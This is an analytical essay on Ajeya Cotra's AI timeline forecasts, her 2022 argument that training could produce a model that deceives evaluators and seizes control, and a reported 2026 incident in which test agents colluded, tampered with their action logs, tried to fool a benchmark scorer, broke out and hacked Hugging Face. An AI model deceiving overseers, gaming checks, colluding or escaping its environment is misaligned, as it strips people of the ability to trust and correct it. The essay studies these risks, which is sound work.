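Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay. He argued that the computation that evolution or a brain used does not tell us how much an engineer will need, because the engineer will build something different, and that the amount needed depends on ideas nobody has had yet. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), paraphrased him as saying that two years before the end of the world, somebody would publish another biological estimate putting AI 30 years away.

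Yudkowsky later summed up his position in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He wrote that neither he nor Cotra knew the date and that her premises were clearly false, but that if she insisted on hearing which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long.

Karnofsky replied that most of the critique attacked assumptions that Cotra had explicitly not made about how people would develop transformative AI. He also thought Yudkowsky had misread how her estimates of computation related to her overall view of timelines. The report gives him some support. Cotra did not claim that AI must repeat evolution, and she put about an 80% chance on the amount of computation in the long-horizon anchor, or less, being enough. This makes the anchors closer to upper bounds on the computation needed than to a prediction of what engineers will build.

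But this does not really answer Yudkowsky's point about the direction of the error. If the anchors are upper bounds, and researchers are also looking for shortcuts nobody has thought of, then a median based on the anchors will tend to be too late. Cotra did allow for better algorithms, so part of the dispute is whether she allowed for enough improvement.

### How the forecast has held up

In February 2026 Alexander revisited the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a comparison by John Crox based on data from the research group Epoch AI. Computation adjusted for better algorithms had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra had expected. She had come close on spending and the price of computation, but algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, whereas she had expected an improvement of roughly 30%. Developers had also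 started running training for longer, which she had not modelled.

That difference moves the forecast by about ten years. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴. Ignoring any limits on growth, developers would reach that amount in about 2041 if compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold. Crox found a similar shift when he put Epoch AI's figures into a later version of the model by Davidson, Cotra's colleague, and the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

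Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress than that, because nobody can directly optimise for a transformative task that no model can yet do. This adjustment accounts for about a quarter of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. Most of the error came from the image data, since algorithms for an easy, well-studied task had less room to improve than those at the frontier.

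The blogger nostalgebraist complained early on that her elaborate model depended on a few rough guesses, and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong ones. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, argued that she should have treated algorithmic progress and hardware prices as uncertain quantities instead of fixed rates. That would have given very early dates more probability.

The choice of anchors, which attracted much of the ridicule, turned out to matter less. Alexander reports that the estimates barely change if one keeps only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. He also thinks Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not yet appeared and existing methods produced results sooner instead.

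Cotra also did much better than some professional forecasters. She had predicted a billion-dollar training run in 2025. According to one reply to Yudkowsky, superforecasters asked in 2022 expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050.

It is also too early to call her 2050 median false by her own definition, because the world economy is nowhere near growing at 20% a year. Another reply defended a median of around 2045 for growth that fast. But many people used the forecast to judge when AI would become powerful and dangerous, which could happen well before the economy grows at that rate, and for that purpose 2050 was probably too late by a decade or more.

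### Did it make AI a higher priority?

Open Philanthropy had asked for the forecast, and Alexander predicted in 2022 that it was "likely to affect millions of dollars in funding". Karnofsky relied on it for his own views. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary on his blog Cold Takes, he called it the most informative forecast he had found, though he considered its many uncertain assumptions a weakness. He also said that only his trust in other people's judgement had influenced his timelines more.

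Cotra's timelines forecast could plausibly have affected budgets. *OpenPhil's update on cause prioritization* describes a plan to divide the organization's money into "buckets" for different worldviews, so that no single set of values would claim everything. Within a bucket for global catastrophes, an earlier date for transformative AI strengthens the case for funding work on AI over work on pandemics, and for spending sooner. Cotra discussed this kind of reasoning with 80,000 Hours in 2021. Besides her work on timelines, she studied how to allocate budgets between worldviews and the expected returns to funding different catastrophic risks, according to Coefficient Giving's profile of her. None of these sources names a budget that changed because of the forecast.

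AI was also a priority well before she started. Open Philanthropy's list of its AI research begins with a 2015 report on the cause and Karnofsky's 2016 explanation of its views. In 2016 he thought a few broadly applicable methods, perhaps based on deep learning, might bring rapid progress on a very wide range of intellectual tasks. He relied heavily on three technical advisers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and warned that they were close friends of his, early in their careers and not representative of the field. He also wrote that his views on the importance of AI risk had changed dramatically over several years.

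Karnofsky estimated in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and Cotra's much longer analysis put the chance at about 15%. Open Philanthropy had already acted on the 10% estimate, so it had little reason to change course at 15%. Her work also wasn't fully independent of the earlier estimate, since Amodei advised on both. Her forecast probably made Karnofsky more confident in a decision he had already taken.

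The 2022 update is better evidence, because it shows what happened when the forecast moved a lot. Cotra wrote that shorter timelines should in theory shift money towards AI and away from areas such as biosecurity. In practice this made no difference, because a shortage of grantmakers was already limiting spending on AI. Muehlhauser told applicants in Open Philanthropy's October 2023 session that for a few years he had been unsure of the AI policy team's strategy and had put off hiring, which he now considered a mistake. A more accurate date for transformative AI would not by itself have solved the shortage of grantmakers or the uncertainty about strategy, though a much earlier date might have made hiring more urgent.

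### Did it affect which grants were made?

Yudkowsky believes it did, and that the effect was harmful. In December 2025 he accused Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, of letting overlong timelines and low estimates of AI risk control their funding. His main examples were Cotra's forecast and a report in which Carlsmith put the risk at about 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that these represented its view, and that MIRI should expect it to base funding decisions on roughly those premises. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines had controlled substantial funds before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

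Several people replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood how grantmakers used the numbers. One wrote that many Open Philanthropy staff had shorter timelines than the forecast, and that most safety funding targeted scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk. The reasoning was that a grant made today has more influence if powerful AI is ten years away than if it is forty years away. Another concluded that the official beliefs had made little difference to grants for technical research.

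This seems right about the choice between projects. A grantmaker whose median forecast for AI is 2050 can still spend most of the money on the chance that it arrives by 2035, and Open Philanthropy's old rule of thumb about backing good researchers didn't depend much on a date. But the replies do not fully answer Yudkowsky, who also argued that applicants tell a funder what it wants to hear. Some may have proposed less urgent work if they thought Open Philanthropy considered the danger distant. Both sides relied on memory, and nobody produced grant records that would show how often this happened.

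They may also have been describing different things. One participant recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared drawing others into building AI. In 2017, staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had estimated their own timelines, and the median of their eight median estimates was 2034. Outsiders could read Cotra's estimate of 2050 but not these private views. That would explain why Yudkowsky saw an organisation committed to long timelines while people closer to it remembered the opposite.

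Open Philanthropy had not formally adopted Cotra's estimate. When she released it in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she asked people not to share the key graphics on social media because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". For an applicant, this disclaimer presumably mattered less than what staff said in person.

The forecast may have had a clearer effect on Cotra's own grants. In 2020 she found that people disagreed about timelines in large part because they had different intuitions about training horizons. Three years later, she funded benchmarks whose hardest tasks would take an expert hours or more. These benchmarks measure finished work, so they don't test training horizons directly, which concern feedback. But if a model trained on short tasks can do day-long ones, that is evidence that it didn't need a long training horizon. Cotra did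 not present the call for benchmarks as a follow-up to the forecast, so this link is an inference.

### Its effect on other forecasters

The report's influence on other researchers is much better documented. Davidson extended the model to include AI speeding up its own development, and had a working version by December 2021, according to an engineer on the project. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains the method to newcomers. AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with Cotra, covers how she made the estimates and how they should affect people's behaviour.

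Her most consequential reader may have been Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. He once called her forecast the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines, though he thought it greatly overestimated how much computation transformative AI would need. He went through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each parameter to the value he believed and got a median of about 2030.

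Yudkowsky took this as proof that the method was empty. He asked why, if the same spreadsheet could give 2030 or 2050, people didn't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for parameters to match. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they were still central to his forecasts.

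## What risks did she see, and how have her views changed?

Cotra's forecasts were about when powerful AI would arrive. Her fullest account of why it might be dangerous is a 2022 essay. Since 2023 she has published most of her views on *Planned Obsolescence*, a blog she started with the journalist Kelsey Piper. They describe its subject as AI futurism and alignment, and they wrote it for a broader audience than the specialist forums.

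According to Ghost's directory page for *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra wrote "Scale, schlep, and systems" in October 2023, while a guest, Luca Righetti, wrote two posts in 2024 about tests for dangerous capabilities. The audio edition credits the 2023 posts to both founders. Cotra wrote all of the 2026 posts discussed below.

In "Scale, schlep, and systems", she attributed the fast progress of language models to larger models and to "schlep", the tedious work of turning them into usable systems. She expected both to improve rapidly. Another 2023 post urged experts to register forecasts for 2024 and 2025 because recent progress had surprised most of them, according to Cotra and Piper in *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*. In *AIs accelerating AI research*, Cotra and Piper described a feedback loop in which researchers delegate work to existing models and so build the next ones faster.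 Much of Cotra's 2026 writing is about whether that loop has started.

### Why training might produce a deceptive model

In 2022, Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* that an AI takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions. The first is that companies race to train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat humanity. The second is that a training method she called "human feedback on diverse tasks" keeps working as models grow, until it produces AI that can do frontier science on its own. The third is that companies make models behave well in everyday use but take only basic precautions against takeover. She thought the second assumption was plausible. She did not claim that the other two were true, but used them to work out what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent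 takeover.

She made the argument through a story about a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do any research job a person can do at a computer. Magma first trains Alex to predict text and video, then to imitate people. It then gives Alex a wide variety of tasks and rewards it based on human evaluations or automatic measures such as a game score. By the end, Alex can make creative long-term plans. It has also learned a lot about its own training by doing machine learning research, reading about models like itself and receiving extensive feedback from people. Cotra calls this situational awareness, and compares Alex to a student who knows how a professor's political biases affect grades.

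Training can reward Alex for dishonesty when it knows better than its evaluators. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by hiding or softening the discovery than by reporting it. Today's evaluators presumably have blind spots too. Cotra called the strategy that such training rewards "playing the training game", a phrase that became the title of one of the blog's first posts. A model that does this tries to look as good as possible to the people who control its rewards, which includes looking safe, and knowingly ignores what they want when following their wishes would reduce its reward.

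Honesty gets as much reward as the training game when the evaluators judge correctly, but less when they make mistakes. Over all of training, honesty can therefore at best match the training game, and only if Magma has removed every situation in which Alex could see that deceit would get more reward. More thoughtful evaluators would make such situations rarer. Magma could also deliberately tempt Alex to deceive and punish it for doing so, but Alex would then get more reward by learning to distinguish these tests from real opportunities to deceive.

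None of this is catastrophic while Magma keeps close control, and Cotra pointed out that employees and politicians manipulate people in similar ways all the time. She expected danger once Magma put hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex to work. Their research would pay for more copies and make each one more capable. People would soon understand so little of it that they could reward only crude results, such as rising profits. At that point, a model that wanted reward could get more by seizing control of the rewards than by earning them. A model with other goals would also have a motive to seize control, since people could still retrain it or shut it down. If Magma caught an early attempt and punished it, Alex might learn to wait for a better chance.

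This would make it very hard to settle by testing whether a model is safe. A safe model and one waiting for a chance to seize power would both pass, and Cotra expected optimists and pessimists to go on citing the same results for years. In her story, Alex seizes power because it has generalised well from its training, so more capable models would increase the risk.

### Objections to the takeover argument

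The least supported part of the argument is the claim that training would find the deceptive strategy and keep it. Some people told Cotra that honesty or obedience might be especially natural for a neural network to learn, so training would favour it even if it earned somewhat less reward. She replied that it would be brittle to bet on training being powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist, yet weak in exactly the way that suits us. That is a good reason for caution, but not evidence about what networks learn. She also thought deception was more likely even where honesty earns as much reward, but did not defend this in the essay.

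Alex might instead want to help people. Cotra accepted that this was more likely than a random goal, because a drive to help would have earned reward early in training. But a helpful Alex would still have had to mislead its evaluators to keep its scores up. Its behaviour would therefore look the same as that of an Alex with quite different goals, and training would not particularly favour the helpful one.

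Others asked whether Alex might have moral objections to seizing power, as most ambitious people do. She answered that people almost totally controlled by a group with different values wouldn't have to be psychopaths to rebel. This reply seems to me too weak to support her others, because it assumes that Alex's values differ from ours, which is part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

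The rewards in the story also don't fully explain the takeover. Magma trains Alex to collect reward up to the end of one episode, meaning one task or series of steps. A model that cared only about the current episode would have little use for permanent power. Cotra's argument for a lasting takeover therefore requires Alex to have learned goals that extend beyond the episode. Training on long, open-ended projects might produce such goals, but this is an extra step in the argument.

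She wrote that she was not confident of even her narrow, conditional claim. Her overall estimate is lower because the claim's assumptions may not hold. While still at Open Philanthropy, she put existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) at about 20–30%. She put the risk from biological catastrophes at 1–3%, relying on a colleague. She nevertheless advised some generalists to move from AI to biosecurity, because fewer people worked on it and more of the useful work was straightforward.

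### Narayanan's case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who had received one of her benchmark grants, agrees that AI will transform the economy but doubts that it will happen suddenly. The magazine Asterisk published a conversation between them in April 2025, Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

Narayanan argued that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. An agent that books travel has to learn from its failures in real organisations, which takes time, and people may not want it to practise on them. He found AI tools that write research reports more useful than shopping agents, because shopping agents' mistakes are expensive. As AI takes over some tasks, people's jobs shift towards the tasks it cannot yet do. He expected the total change to be drastic but spread over decades.

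Cotra thought companies might find a way around this limit. After enough practice on games, code and simulations, a model might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. She also worried that companies would use AI mostly to improve AI and put little effort into products. Outsiders would then see few effects until a very capable system appeared. Slow adoption in medicine or law would not prevent this. She was asking where the first explosive consequences would occur, whereas Narayanan was mostly describing how long AI would take to spread everywhere.

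They also disagreed about how to stay safe. Narayanan would assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and he wanted society to build defences against weak models before strong ones arrive. Cotra objected that misaligned systems might coordinate with each other, so defenders could not simply rely on some AIs to keep others in check. She asked what he would do if a trial found that AI could talk high school students through making smallpox. He said he would rather control the materials than pause AI, but accepted that some kind of pause could be warranted if the evidence was compelling and the pause would keep the capability from attackers.

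Narayanan described evidence that would change his mind. An agent that could reliably plan a wedding would be "super convincing", even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. A good general assistant that people wanted to use for email and flights would also convince him. He would change his views substantially if companies were internally giving AI systems the authority of team leaders and letting them move significant amounts of money.

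### What she wanted AI companies to do

In the 80,000 Hours interview in late 2025, Cotra said AI would probably surpass the best human experts at everything they can do remotely from a computer in the early 2030s. She thought such systems might need only another year or two to control enough machinery to make more of themselves, from raw materials to finished chips.

She did not think this view was extreme among technologists, but she found that many of them meant something much weaker by similar words. On a panel the year before, about seven of ten speakers had predicted that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything humans can, but eight had also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next decade. Cotra was in neither group. When she asked about the contradiction, some panellists switched to a milder definition.

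Her main policy proposal followed from the worry she had raised with Narayanan. Companies publish test results when they release a model, but they could keep a much stronger one for their own research. She wanted each company to report its highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Because benchmarks overstate real-world ability, she wanted to know what share of code changes AI had both mostly written and mostly reviewed, which would show how far people had stopped checking the work. She also wanted companies to report their worst safety incidents, including any in which a model lied about something important and covered up the logs.

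Companies had reasons to resist disclosure, since fast progress attracts imitators, slow progress worries investors, and safety incidents are embarrassing. An outside body could publish combined figures, but there are so few companies that people could often guess which one was responsible. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested confidential reports to government. Cotra thought this was better than nothing but preferred publication, because a small government team would struggle to interpret the data and persuade people to act on it.

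If the figures showed that AI had taken over AI research, she wanted companies to redirect as much AI labour as possible from building stronger models to protecting people from them. They might have only six to eighteen months before AI far exceeded human abilities. A leading company that did this alone would risk being overtaken, so companies would have to coordinate.

Cotra herself acknowledged that under this plan, safety researchers would depend on AI systems they might not be able to trust. Checking everything the systems did would slow the work, but checking less might give them the power to take over. A model playing the training game would be an especially bad choice for this work, since it might do well on whatever people could check and badly on the rest.

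### Her forecasts in 2026

In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. She gave a 5% chance that AI would outperform top experts in every field, and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control.

Her forecast for software was out of date within two months. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. In January the record was about five hours, and she expected 24 hours by December. But in February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model solved 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised her December forecast to over 100 hours.

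She also questioned whether time horizons would mean much beyond that point. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, but teams routinely break a year-long project into pieces of a few weeks. If agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage others, and together they might finish projects of almost any size. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because someone has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it up. She still thought full automation of AI research was much more likely over the next three to five years than in 2026, and she kept her estimate for 2026 at about 10%.

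In August she graded ten other predictions in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In January she had given each easier task about an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year, and each harder task about a 20% chance.

| Area | Easier task | Status in August | Harder task | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player who has practised Slay the Spire 2 for 50 hours | Not done |
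| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done, but possible by December |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

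Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The tally alone suggests a smaller difference, since her probabilities implied five successes by December and there were three or four with about 60% of the period gone. Her figure also depends partly on how close she thought AI was to completing the remaining tasks, and on mathematics, where AI was far ahead of her expectations. She noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI.

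The evidence on her dispute with Narayanan is mixed. He was right that messy real-world work would be hard for AI, and Cotra was sure that no agent had planned a wedding from start to finish. But as she had feared, AI was advancing much faster in work that companies can train it to do and check on their own computers.

The strongest evidence for her view came in November from METR, which had been given unusual access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A year earlier, Cotra had described a METR trial in which AI tools slowed software developers down, though she did not expect that to last. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably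 accounted for most of the acceleration.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic had said only that it might soon cross it. Cotra had not worked on her colleagues' investigation or seen the unredacted report. She is probably right about the threshold, but this is not certain because METR's range extends well below a doubling.

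She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That is far earlier than the early 2030s, but the projection is conditional, so it should not be read as her new median. It also doesn't fully meet Narayanan's test, which was about AI receiving authority across a whole company. Still, *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Cotra calling the METR report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years and "much bigger than the Hugging Face attack".

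### The Hugging Face investigation

In that attack, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents had done at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, where Cotra had been a board member. OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

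The agents were working separately on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and some 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had a universal cheat for the benchmark within four hours. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got their answers, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. Most of the attackers were trying to get information about the scorer.

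In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra wrote that her initial idea of the incident was fundamentally mistaken. She had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately and gone looking for answers. She was surprised that some sacrificed their own tasks to benefit the group, and that some tampered with the record of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another.

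She felt that this was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier, when single agents edited tests or found answer files. The figure is a judgement about how far behaviour had moved, not a probability. After some readers took her to be predicting a takeover within six months, she explained that she expected agents would by then probably be capable of maintaining a hidden presence inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gain control as it handed over more of its work.

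Moody (2026) objected to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*. One of Cotra's readers similarly suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task, and that hiding information helped them do it. This describes much of what happened well, but it doesn't contradict her 2022 argument, which needs only a situation where deceit is advantageous. The agents that gave up their own tasks are harder to explain this way. They also don't fit the simplest version of Cotra's story, in which each copy of Alex maximises its own reward.

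In her conversation with Narayanan, Cotra had warned that AI systems might coordinate against human control, and in this incident hundreds did so to cheat on a test. Narayanan had expected dangerous behaviour to appear first in a smaller form that people could learn from, and this was such a case. In *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Patel (2026) introduced his interview of Cotra with the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." Cotra doubted that the next case would be as easy to see, because these agents were trying to fool a scoring program. She thought they could easily have hidden their tracks better if they had been trying to fool people.

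The investigators themselves faced the problem of relying on AI for safety work. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyse thousands of pages of transcripts, and the newsletter Platformer quotes them admitting they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They had not noticed it lying, but were not confident that they would have.
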